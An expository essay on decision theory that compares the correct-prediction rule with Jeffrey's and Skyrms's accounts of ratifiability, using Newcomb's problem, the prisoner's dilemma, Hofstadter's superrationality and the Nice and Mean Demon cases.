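# Ratifiability and self-fulfilling prediction when a predictor can misjudge the agent

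## Decisions whose payoff depends on a prediction of them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome of each act depends on something the agent does not know. In most textbook problems the unknown is a plain fact about the world, such as whether it will rain. In a smaller class of problems it is a prediction of what the agent will do. Someone has already made the prediction and acted on it, so the payoff depends on the prediction as well as on the act. A penalty kick in football has roughly this form, because a shot to the left is worth much less to the striker if the goalkeeper expected it and is already diving left.

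One way to handle such problems is to suppose, for each act, that the predictor has foreseen it, and then pick the act with the highest payoff. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed another test, which is whether an act is *ratifiable*, meaning roughly that it still looks best once the agent supposes they have chosen it. The two tests can give different results, and predictors who make mistakes complicate both.

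An agent chooses one act from a list. Beforehand, a predictor predicts which act the agent will choose, and the agent does not learn the prediction. The payoff u(a, p) is what the agent gets for doing act a when the predictor predicted act p. If the prediction is right, the agent gets u(a, a).

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already examined the agent. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

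| | Predictor predicted one box | Predictor predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

u(one, one) is $1,000,000 and u(both, both) is $1,000. The other two cells contain the payoffs when the predictor has misjudged the agent. The agent cares only about getting as much money as possible.

People disagree about whether to take one box or both. Nozick reviewed letters about the puzzle from readers of *Scientific American*, and his comments appeared in Martin Gardner's column there in 1974 (Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both, with 39% choosing both boxes and 31% choosing one in a 2020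 survey.

Nozick stipulated that in Newcomb's problem the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will let a coin decide. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) finds this restriction unmotivated, since people randomise in ordinary games. The restriction makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because the usual arguments all favour a definite act, but in some other prediction problems it matters a great deal whether the agent can randomise.

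### Two expected payoffs

Both camps weigh payoffs by probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use.

Write q(p | a) for the probability that the predictor predicted p, given that the agent does a. The *evidential value* of an act uses these conditional probabilities:

V(a) = Σ q(p | a) · u(a, p), summing over every act p that the predictor might have predicted.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that an agent should do the act with the highest V. *Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should maximise *causal expected utility*, which uses the agent's present probability P(p) for each prediction and keeps it the same for every act:

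U(a) = Σ P(p) · u(a, p).

Take a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 whichever act the agent does, so that q(one | one) and q(both | both) are both 0.99. Then

V(one) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and evidential decision theorists take one box. For the causal calculation, let x be the agent's present probability that the predictor predicted one box:

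U(one) = 1,000,000x

U(both) = 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever probability x the agent gives to the opaque box containing $1,000,000. The predictor's accuracy still plays a small role, because x depends on what the agent expects to do. An agent who is evenly torn should set x at 0.5, which gives expected payoffs of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. An agent who is almost sure of taking both should set x near 0.01, which gives about $10,000 and $11,000. This constant gap is a special feature of Newcomb's problem. In other prediction problems the gap can change sign during deliberation, and ratifiability was partly a response to this instability.

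The constant gap is the *dominance argument* in another form. One act dominates another if it pays more in every state of the world. Here, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is in the box.

Dominance reasoning can fail when the states are not independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she will pass, and wasted effort if she will fail, so she had better not study. Her reasoning fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the dispute over Newcomb's problem as one about what "independent" means. The contents of the opaque box are independent of the choice if independence means that the act has no *influence* on the state, but not if it means that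 the act does not change the state's *probability*.

Nozick showed how much this matters by relabelling the columns so that the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or $0, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, the new states have the same probability whatever the agent does, so they suit the evidential theorist. They do not suit the causal theorist, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's act determines whether it is correct.

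### Evidence without influence

An act can be evidence about a prediction that it does not cause, and the usual explanation is that the two share a cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first, and none runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent does not know what was predicted. Arrows run to both from facts about the agent, such as age, education and habits of decision, which incline the agent towards an act and give the predictor a basis for the prediction. Someone who learns the act can therefore infer something about the prediction, much as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm that it does not cause.

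Nozick's own example was a man who does not know which of two men, S or T, is his father. S died young of an inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene. Suppose that the gene also brings a tendency towards scholarly life. The son is choosing between graduate school, which he would somewhat prefer, and professional baseball. Becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die in his thirties. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should therefore play baseball to avoid the disease, because the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father is but not who his father is.

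Nozick had admitted in 1969 that the example has a weakness. The son's preference for academic life should already be evidence of the gene, so he would learn little more from the choice itself. In Gardner's column, Nozick also warned against using an easy case to settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case hard may be a reason to decide it differently. The gene case still establishes the more limited point that dominance is not discredited merely because the probabilities vary with the act.

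In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, the causal theorist Robert Stalnaker proposed weighing each state by the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that state would obtain", instead of by the conditional probability of the state given the act (Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*). When the act has no influence on the prediction, the probability of that conditional equals the present probability of the prediction, which gives the formula for U above. Stalnaker wrote that only an ostrich would count mere evidence of a good state as a reason to act. Lewis likewise objected that evidential decision theory commends a policy of "managing the news" (Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*).

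### The case for each answer

The case for taking one box rests mostly on results. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand, and the agent knows this before choosing. If the agent's only goal is money, deliberately joining the poorer group seems perverse.

On the other side, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains an argument for taking both boxes that does not mention dominance. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what the advice would be even without such a friend, and it is hard to see why advice the agent would follow on hearing it should lose its force because nobody is there to give it.

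Two-boxers still have to explain why they end up poor. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that they never had a choice about the million. The box was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis did not think this answer would persuade one-boxers, because they don't face the same problem. No predictor could credibly promise a million to anyone about to make the choice with the lower evidential value, since the promise would raise that choice's evidential value above its rival's. So one-boxers never have to say, as two-boxers do, that an agent can foresee the rational choice leaving them poorer. Lewis called the result a standoff.

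Sjölander tries to get past the standoff by fixing a standard of success in advance: which theory would leave people richer if a policy-maker trained a whole population in it. Let Δ be the amount by which causal training, compared with evidential training, raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Evidential training leaves people richer if Δ is greater than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor looks only at things that training doesn't change, such as age, Δ is zero and the population with causal training ends up $1,000 per person richer. This result is helpful, but it ranks ways of training people, not acts. A two-boxer can accept it, and agree that it would be wise to become the sort of person who takes one box, while still holding that anyone now facing the boxes should take both.

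The underlying disagreement between the two sides seems to be about what an agent compares when deliberating. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who expects to take both boxes has no intelligible aim in doing so, and is left only with the aim of getting more than they would have got by taking one. Stalnaker had described deliberation as exactly that comparison, between what will happen if one acts and what would happen if one acted otherwise.

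### Predictors that err

None of this requires a nearly infallible predictor. Rearranging the formula for V shows that taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever q(one | one) exceeds q(one | both) by more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Nozick supposed in 1969 that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

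The predictor also need not be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it never mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer but recognises only 2% of one-boxers, V still favours taking one box, by 20,000 to 1,000. Whether such a predictor counts as accurate depends on which kind of accuracy is meant.

The probability q(p | a) is also the agent's own, given everything the agent knows, and it can differ from the predictor's public record. Neal discusses a contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out before deciding that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. The predictor may be right 99% of the time across all contestants, but for her q(one | one) and q(one | both) are both close to zero, and evidential and causal theorists alike would tell her to take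 both boxes.

At the opposite extreme, the agent knows that the predictor is right. This rules out the two outcomes in which the predictor errs, so the choice appears to be between a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. Many people then find one-boxing irresistible. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows the philosopher Howard Sobel, is that certainty changes nothing important, because an agent who takes one box is sure to get a million but would still have done better by taking both. This reply relies on an outcome that the agent is certain will not occur, and the two sides disagree about whether she should ignore that outcome when choosing.

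## The correct-prediction rule: compare acts as if each were predicted correctly

An agent who trusts the predictor might adopt the rule of choosing the act that is best given that the prediction about it is correct. This wording has two readings, and in Newcomb's problem one favours taking one box while the other favours taking both.

### Two readings of the rule

On the first reading, the agent compares the payoff each act would have if the predictor had foreseen it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The *correct-prediction rule* is to choose the act a with the highest u(a, a).

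On the second reading, the agent supposes that the predictor foresaw a candidate act and asks whether another act would pay more given that prediction. An act a passes if u(a, a) is at least as high as u(b, a) for every alternative b. Taking one box fails, because u(one, one) is $1,000,000 and u(both, one) is $1,001,000. Taking both boxes passes, because u(both, both) is $1,000 and u(one, both) is $0. Jeffrey's ratifiability is a version of this test.

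In the Newcomb table, the prediction matches the act in the cells on the diagonal. The first reading compares these cells with each other, and the second compares cells within a column. The first always gives an answer, since some matched payoff must be the highest or tie for it. The second is a test that several acts, or none, might pass.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, traces the difference to what the agent believes about the act she didn't take. Suppose she takes one box, as predicted. Had she taken both, she would have got $1,000 if the predictor would still have been right, or $1,001,000 if the prediction would have stayed the same. Fourny thinks the usual statement of Newcomb's problem leaves open which of these holds. That seems right, because the statement describes the predictor's record, which covers only what people actually did.

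### The argument for the first reading

The case for the correct-prediction rule is short:

1. The prediction will be right whichever act I choose.
2. So only the matched cells of the table can occur.
3. So I should choose the act with the best matched cell.

The first premise is stronger than the claim that the prediction is right. A predictor who predicts "one box" for everybody is right about a one-boxer, but would have been wrong about her if she had taken both boxes. The phrase "whichever act I choose" also covers the act the agent does not do, and it can be understood in two ways when applied to that act.

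Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is true only if something like a second gunman was waiting. Similarly, a perfect record makes it very credible that if I take both boxes, the predictor predicted both. It is a further claim that if I *were* to take both boxes, the predictor *would have* predicted both. Causal decision theorists accept the first claim about the predictor and reject the second, because the prediction has already been made.

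The second step depends on what "can occur" means. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno distinguishes what an agent believes to be possible from what is causally possible. An agent who is certain that the prediction is right should give the unmatched cells zero probability, but that doesn't make those cells causally impossible. Similarly, a person at an open window may be certain that they won't jump and still be able to.

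The third step treats the matched cells as the agent's options. But the opaque box is already full or already empty, so only one matched cell and one unmatched cell are open to her. She would be comparing a payoff she can get with one she can't, without knowing which is which. To defend the comparison, a one-boxer has to hold that the prediction would have been different if the act had been different.

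So the argument works if the first premise has its stronger sense throughout, but the predictor's record supports only the weaker sense. A defender of the rule needs another reason to think the prediction would still have matched the act if the agent had acted differently. The most promising reason is that the predictor, or whatever plays the predictor's part, reasons the same way as the agent.

### Superrationality

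The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built the best-known form of the rule on this idea in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He applied it to the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $3 | $0 |
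| **Agent defects** | $5 | $1 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this game consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, even though nobody in it makes a prediction. In his version each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction, and Lewis thought this difference inessential. A prediction need not come before the act, and nobody has to hold it as an opinion. All the problem requires is a process that the agent cannot influence and that tends to match what she does. A replica of the agent in a replica of her situation would serve well, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice.

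We can therefore treat the other player's move as the prediction, which is correct when both players make the same move. An agent who follows the correct-prediction rule cooperates, because u(C, C) is $3 and u(D, D) is $1. On the second reading, cooperation fails because u(D, C) is $5, which is more than u(C, C), and defection passes because u(C, D) is $0, which is less than u(D, D).

Hofstadter expected the moves to match because reasoning is the same for everyone. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, two players who reason well will both find it, and because the game is symmetric, it will be the same move for each. Either both cooperate or both defect, so each player need only ask which of those is better. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason well, rely on one another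 to do so, rely on one another to rely on it, and so on.

*Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) records that Lawrence Davis had already defended an argument of this kind in 1977. Lewis pointed out that the likeness need not come from rationality, since two people prone to the same sort of irrationality will also tend to choose alike.

The comparison with arithmetic supports the claim that the players' moves will match, but it gives less support to cooperation. A schoolgirl who knows that everyone will get the same answer does not pick the answer she would like everyone to have. If causal decision theorists are right, defection is rational, and rational players will match by all defecting. Hofstadter saw that the matching holds whichever move the players settle on, and he called the solution "a benign circle of logic". He must also assume that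 players may use the fact that they will match as a premise in deciding what to do, which his critics do not grant.

The rule also applies to mixed acts, for which a match means that both players use the same probabilities, even if chance then gives them different moves. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which rises all the way to p = 1, so certain cooperation is still best. This depends on the payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), independent randomising can leave both players better off than mutual cooperation when a lone defector and a lone cooperator together get more than two cooperators do. If the lone defector's prize is $10 instead of $5, the formula becomes 1 + 8p − 6p². The best common probability of cooperating is then two-thirds, worth about $3.67 to each player.

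In another of Hofstadter's games, randomising is the only way to win anything. Each of twenty people may send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, the sender wins a billion dollars. If all twenty make the same definite choice, nobody wins. If each sends with probability 1/20, the chance of exactly one telegram is about 38%, and each player has a little under a 2% chance of the billion. A player who rolls a die to decide, and gets a result against sending, will notice that she now has nothing to lose by sending. Hofstadter replied that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to abide by it. She is tempted because she is using the second reading, holding the other players' behaviour fixed and looking for a better option.

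Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom chose one move to play against all the others. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Even the cooperators gave him little comfort, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Martin Gardner defected with regret and said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox.

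One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. Buresh noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against such a group paid far more. Hofstadter thought this inconsistent, because Buresh used his own mind as evidence about everyone else until the last step, when he treated his decision as separate from theirs. But the members of this group did not all choose alike, and anyone who had cooperated because they assumed otherwise would have lost money. Superrationality is advice for players who have good reason to think they are dealing with others of the same kind.

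### Being told that the choices will match

Suppose somebody reliable announces the match, so the agent does not have to infer it. The online post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes a game in which two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The first player is going to choose A. The second player hears either "you will make the same choice as the other player" or "the other player will choose A". After the first announcement, she compares the outcome where both choose A with the outcome where both choose B. After the second, she compares the outcome where both choose A with the outcome where only she chooses B. She chooses A in either case, so both announcements are true whichever one she heard.

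The first player's situation is the same in both cases. Only the second player's information differs, and this changes the alternative she compares with choosing A. The post concludes that, in such problems, what would have happened otherwise depends more on the agent's knowledge than on the physical world.

The two comparisons favor the same act in that game, but they favor different acts with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and another player who is going to cooperate. An agent who is told only that the choices will match compares $3 for cooperating with $1 for defecting, so she cooperates. If she is told instead that the other player will cooperate, she compares $3 with $5 and defects. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent in the first case lost $2 because she wasn't told that the other player would cooperate. A defender of the rule will answer that if she had been going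 to defect, nobody could truthfully have told her that her choice would match the other player's.

A commenter on the post objected that guaranteeing matching choices changes the game, because it removes some of the outcomes. This is a serious objection to the rule. If the unmatched outcomes are gone, the agent is choosing between $3 and $1, and nobody disputes that she should take the $3. But if they are still in the game, she needs a reason to ignore them.

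### The unmatched cell

Causal decision theorists think there is no such reason. Lewis held that a prisoner should defect no matter how certain both prisoners are that they will decide alike, because one prisoner's choice does not affect the other's. An agent who cooperates with a cooperator could have had $5 by defecting, even if she was never going to defect.

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, puts the objection in terms of stability. Andrea and Bryan each face one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Andrea accepts the symmetry argument, settles on silence and expects Bryan to be silent too. She then sees that confessing would save her a year. Collins concludes that silence is not rational, since a rational choice should survive comparison with its alternatives. In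 effect, this applies the second reading to the act that the first reading selected. A defender can reply that if the prospect of saving a year moves Andrea to confess, it will move Bryan as well.

Hofstadter made this reply with a story about two friends who share the same taste in music. Two concerts fall on the same night, and one friend plans to hear the better one, hoping the other will go to the second and report back. But the shared taste that would make the report worth having also sends the other friend to the better concert. A player who defects in the hope of $5 makes the same mistake, because she expects a like-minded person to think differently. The story is less effective against a player who defects because $1 is better than nothing, and the dominance argument covers her too.

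Hofstadter also held that a player should cooperate even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. When a schoolchild corrects 49 to 39, the answers in the other children's envelopes do not change, but the child now expects them to be 39. Lewis could accept this and still object that expecting better answers does not improve the answers already in the envelopes.

John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), denied that the agent gains only a better opinion. He imagined a universe whose two halves mirror each other exactly, so that whenever he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He does not cause the second throw, but he can make certain that it happens, since if he were to throw, his double would too. Leslie called this *quasi-causing* and thought it just as good as causing for getting things done. To answer the dominance argument, he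 replaced the replica with an actor who watches the agent and tries to copy each move. The payoff table is the same, and defecting still looks better in both columns, but everyone agrees that the agent should cooperate.

The actor example proves that the table alone cannot settle the matter, because it does not show how the two choices are connected. Lewis would accept this, since his argument for defecting requires that the agent have no influence on the other player, and she does influence the actor. The mirrored universe is harder for him, because the stronger sense of the first premise seems true there without any influence. Fourny, following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, likewise argues that a lack of causation does not guarantee that the prediction would have stayed the same.

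Bonanno defines a choice as rational if it is the best one given what the agent wants and believes. A player who believes that her opponent will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects is therefore rational to cooperate. Critics have to object to the belief itself, and they usually do so by requiring a player to keep her beliefs about her opponent's move fixed while she considers her own alternatives. Bonanno doubts that rationality requires this. Game theorists already allow a third party to expect two players to act alike without influencing each other, for instance because they went to the same business school. He concludes that it may be far-fetched for a player to believe the same about herself and her opponent, but it is not necessarily irrational.

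Bonanno makes the step from the third party to the player look easier than it is. The third party only has to form expectations, and the conditional "if one player cooperates, the other does" is enough for that. But the player has to act, and causal decision theorists deny that this kind of conditional is a good enough basis for acting.

Defenders of the rule also need to say which correlations count. Arbital's example, much like Nozick's gene, is a parasite once thought to make infected people fonder of cats, so that petting a cat would be evidence of infection. Under *logical decision theory*, which Arbital presents, an agent should choose as if she were setting her decision procedure's output everywhere it runs. A predictor who simulates her runs that procedure but the parasite does not, so she takes one box and pets the cat. The theory's supporters do not yet have a general method for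 determining what else would be different if a procedure had given a different output.

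## The ratifiable act: best on the supposition that it is chosen

In Richard Jeffrey's test, the agent supposes that she has settled on an act, works out what she would then believe about the prediction, and checks whether the act still looks best given those beliefs. She does not consider what else would be different if she had acted differently.

### Jeffrey's rule

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey told agents to choose the act with the highest evidential value, without using any notion of cause. According to Rabinowicz's *Om ratifikationismen* (1985), Jeffrey assumed at the time that an act which certainly has no influence on a state does not change the state's probability. If that were true, evidential value and causal expected utility would be the same whenever the agent cannot influence the states, and a separate causal theory would be unnecessary. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample.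 Jeffrey came to think that a rational agent takes both boxes and that his theory gave the wrong answer.

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey tried to get the right answer to Newcomb's problem without appealing to causes. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He distinguished the agent's final decision from the act that carries it out. A decision to take one box is normally as good a sign of the prediction as actually taking one box. Once the agent supposes that she has decided, the act provides no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so its value as news no longer affects the comparison. A decision to do *a* is ratifiable if, given that decision, no alternative has a higher evidential value than *a*.

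When a predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who supposes that she has decided to take one box is 99% sure that the million is there, and she stays 99% sure even if she imagines taking both boxes after all. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $991,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided to take both, the probability that the million is there is 1%. Taking both then has an expected value of $11,000 and taking one has an expected value of $10,000, so the decision to take both is ratifiable.

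The comparison makes sense only if the agent might decide on one act and do another. Otherwise "she takes both boxes, having finally decided to take only one" has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Rabinowicz doubts that such slips are always possible. Someone who has finally decided to stay at home may fail to do so, but it is unclear whether she could go to the cinema instead without having changed her mind.

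Slips also led to the counterexample that turned Jeffrey against the rule. He had applied it to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, in which each serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. If one prisoner's slips are no evidence about the other's, only confessing is ratifiable, as Jeffrey wanted. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen then suggested that whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. Suppose I have decided to confess. If I stayed silent after all, that would be a sign that the other prisoner was also staying silent, so I would expect about one year in prison instead of four. Now only silence is ratifiable, but Jeffrey still thought the prisoners should confess.

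Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, reports that Jeffrey changed his mind while finishing the edition that introduced the rule, where he admits with an "alas!" that it does not handle every troublesome case. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* says more bluntly that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

Sobel found van Fraassen's story far-fetched, because changing one's mind does not count as a slip, and the things that do, such as a stroke, seldom happen to two prisoners at once. He offered a more ordinary example, in which a woman in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal sign when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will go and buy some only if the sign influences her. Since there is probably no popcorn, the sensible choice is to stay in her seat. But if she decided to stay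 and then found herself walking to the lobby, the most likely explanation would be the sign. Going therefore has a higher evidential value than staying on the supposition that she has decided to stay, so staying fails Jeffrey's test. Going passes because a decision to go is already strong evidence of popcorn, and a slip from that decision, such as being hit by a truck, would have nothing to do with whether there is any.

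Both counterexamples depend on what an agent would learn from failing to carry out her decision. It is odd for the choice between two boxes to depend on this, and a definition of ratifiability doesn't need to include it.

### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, starts from causal expected utility. For any proposition P, let U(A | P) be the causal expected utility of act A after the agent has conditioned on P, that is, after she has replaced her probability for each state with its probability given P. To test an act, she conditions on the proposition that she does it. In a prediction problem the states are the possible predictions, so

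U(b | a) = Σ q(p | a) · u(b, p), summing over every act p that the predictor might have predicted.

Act a is *ratifiable* if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every alternative b.

In U(b | a), a is the act the agent supposes she has chosen, which fixes her beliefs about the prediction, and b is the act she evaluates given those beliefs. When the two acts are the same, the formula is the one for evidential value, so U(a | a) = V(a). Skyrms points out that this holds only for the act under test. To test a, the agent compares U(a | a) with U(b | a) for each rival b. If she used V(b) instead, she would be applying the evidential rule.

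If the predictor is perfect, q(a | a) is 1 and U(b | a) is u(b, a), so the agent compares acts within a single column. If the predictor sometimes errs, the agent has to average over several columns, weighting each by the probability of that prediction given a.

The definition draws on two theories that had been rivals. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work causal decision theorists build on, gave probabilities to states but not to acts, so his theory contains no probability of a state given an act. Jeffrey gave probabilities to both acts and states, which supplies q(p | a), but his theory doesn't identify which propositions are states that the agent cannot influence, so the agent has to use causal judgement to pick them out.

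A bad choice of states can reverse the result. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem uses Nozick's relabelled states, "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which her act helps to determine, and is certain that the predictor is perfect. Whichever act she supposes she chooses, she is sure the predictor is right, so each act b gets u(b, b), its payoff when correctly predicted. Taking one box would then pass the test, with a payoff of $1,000,000, and taking both would fail, with a payoff of $1,000. The test would become the correct-prediction rule. The same formula can therefore give both readings of "best given that the prediction is correct", depending on whether the agent holds fixed the prediction or its correctness.

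In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) uses an equivalent definition and finds the same two steps in ordinary game theory. In his example, the agent gets 3 or 0 from her first act and 10 or 2 from her second, depending on which of two replies the other player makes. She is sure that the other player will make the best reply to whatever she does, so she expects 3 from the first act and 2 from the second. To form that expectation, she reasons backwards from her own act to the other player's. But neither player can influence the other, so she must then hold the other player's act fixed while she compares her alternatives. If she supposes that she does the first act, the second would have given her 10, and only the second act is ratifiable.

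Skyrms's definition also gives a different result in the cinema case. If the woman supposes that she stays in her seat, she becomes even surer that there is no popcorn, so a trip to the lobby looks pointless and staying passes the test. Going also passes, which creates a different difficulty, because she still has to choose between the two acts.

The definition gives up Jeffrey's original aim, because an agent who has already separated acts from states by their causal relations could calculate causal expected utility directly. Skyrms accepts this, and thinks ratifiability is interesting for what it shows about deliberation, self-knowledge and games.

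### One ratifiable act, two or none

Skyrms discusses two other problems alongside Newcomb's. In the *Nice Demon*, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will do and arranges to reward her if it is right. She gets 1 for a correctly predicted Act 1, 2 for a correctly predicted Act 2, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. In the *Mean Demon*, the demon arranges to penalize her if it is right. She loses 50 for a correctly predicted Act 1, 100 for a correctly predicted Act 2, and nothing if the prediction is wrong.

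With a perfect predictor, the test runs as follows.

| Problem | Act the agent supposes she does | Payoff of that act | Payoff of the other act, same prediction | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | No |
| | Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | Yes |
| **Nice Demon** | Act 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| | Act 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| **Mean Demon** | Act 1 | −50 | 0 | No |
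| | Act 2 | −100 | 0 | No |

The correct-prediction rule picks one box in Newcomb's problem, Act 2 in the Nice Demon and Act 1 in the Mean Demon. Of these choices, only Act 2 in the Nice Demon is ratifiable, and the ratifiability test does not single it out, since Act 1 passes as well. Each act in the Nice Demon supports itself. An agent who is sure that she will do Act 1 is sure that the demon has prepared for Act 1, which makes Act 1 the better choice. In the Mean Demon each act undermines itself. A mixed act could be ratifiable there if the agent can randomise without penalty and the demon cannot foresee the result, but Skyrms warns that nobody is entitled to assume those conditions.

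### Where a ratifiable act leads

Skyrms proves that, under fairly weak conditions, if an agent picks a ratifiable act and does it, the act will be *choiceworthy*, by which he means that it has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of action.

In the simplest model of deliberation, a ratifiable act is by definition best once the agent has chosen it. She chooses a, does it, and conditions on having done it. Her new probability for each prediction p is her old q(p | a), so her new causal expected utility for each act b is her old U(b | a). If a was ratifiable, no act now has a higher causal expected utility than a. The same holds if she becomes sure of a gradually, as long as the probabilities of the predictions given each act don't change along the way.

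But they might not stay the same. She may think of something halfway through that changes her view of how the predictor works, and an act that was ratifiable at the start may stop being so. Skyrms's theorem covers this case too, if the conditional probabilities change continuously and the chosen act is ratifiable throughout some final stretch of deliberation, however short. The proof is by contradiction:

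1. Suppose that the agent ends up certain of doing a, but that some other act b then has a higher causal expected utility.
2. Because a has probability 1 at that moment, conditioning on it changes nothing. So U(b | a) is also higher than U(a | a) at that moment.
3. Both quantities depend continuously on the conditional probabilities, which themselves change continuously. So U(b | a) must already have been higher a little earlier.
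4. In that case a was not ratifiable just before the end, which contradicts the assumption.

The guarantee concerns the agent's beliefs after she has chosen, which may be very different from those she started with. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, the agent starts with a 90% probability that the demon predicted Act 1. By those probabilities, Act 1 is worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2. Yet Act 2 is ratifiable, and if she did it, she would then be certain that it was the better act.

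Should she be guided by the beliefs she has or by the ones she would have after choosing? Rabinowicz defends the present ones in a similar case. Before choosing, the agent thinks that the belief she would acquire is probably false, even if her evidence would by then support it well, and it is hard to see why she should act on it. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz states the opposing view that choosing provides information about what the predictor did, and a rational agent ought to take relevant information into account. Skyrms's theorem does not settle this question, because "choiceworthy at the moment of action" already takes the later beliefs as the standard.

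### Do the two theories agree in the end?

Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells also hoped to show that evidential and causal decision theory agree at the moment of action. If an agent watches her own deliberation and keeps updating on where it is heading, then by the time she acts, she should know her inclinations so well that the act gives her no new evidence. The two theories would then disagree only about agents who had not finished deliberating.

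The two values coincide at that moment for the act she does, because an act with probability 1 gives her no new evidence. But the acts she rejects now have probability zero, so the probability of a prediction given one of them is zero divided by zero, and they have no evidential value to compare. Skyrms therefore uses the limit of their evidential values as the agent approaches certainty about her choice.

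He then proves that no coherent model of deliberation in which the conditional probabilities change continuously can make the two theories agree in the limit from every coherent starting point. "Coherent" means that no set of bets at the agent's own prices guarantees that she loses money. The proof needs only the Nice Demon.

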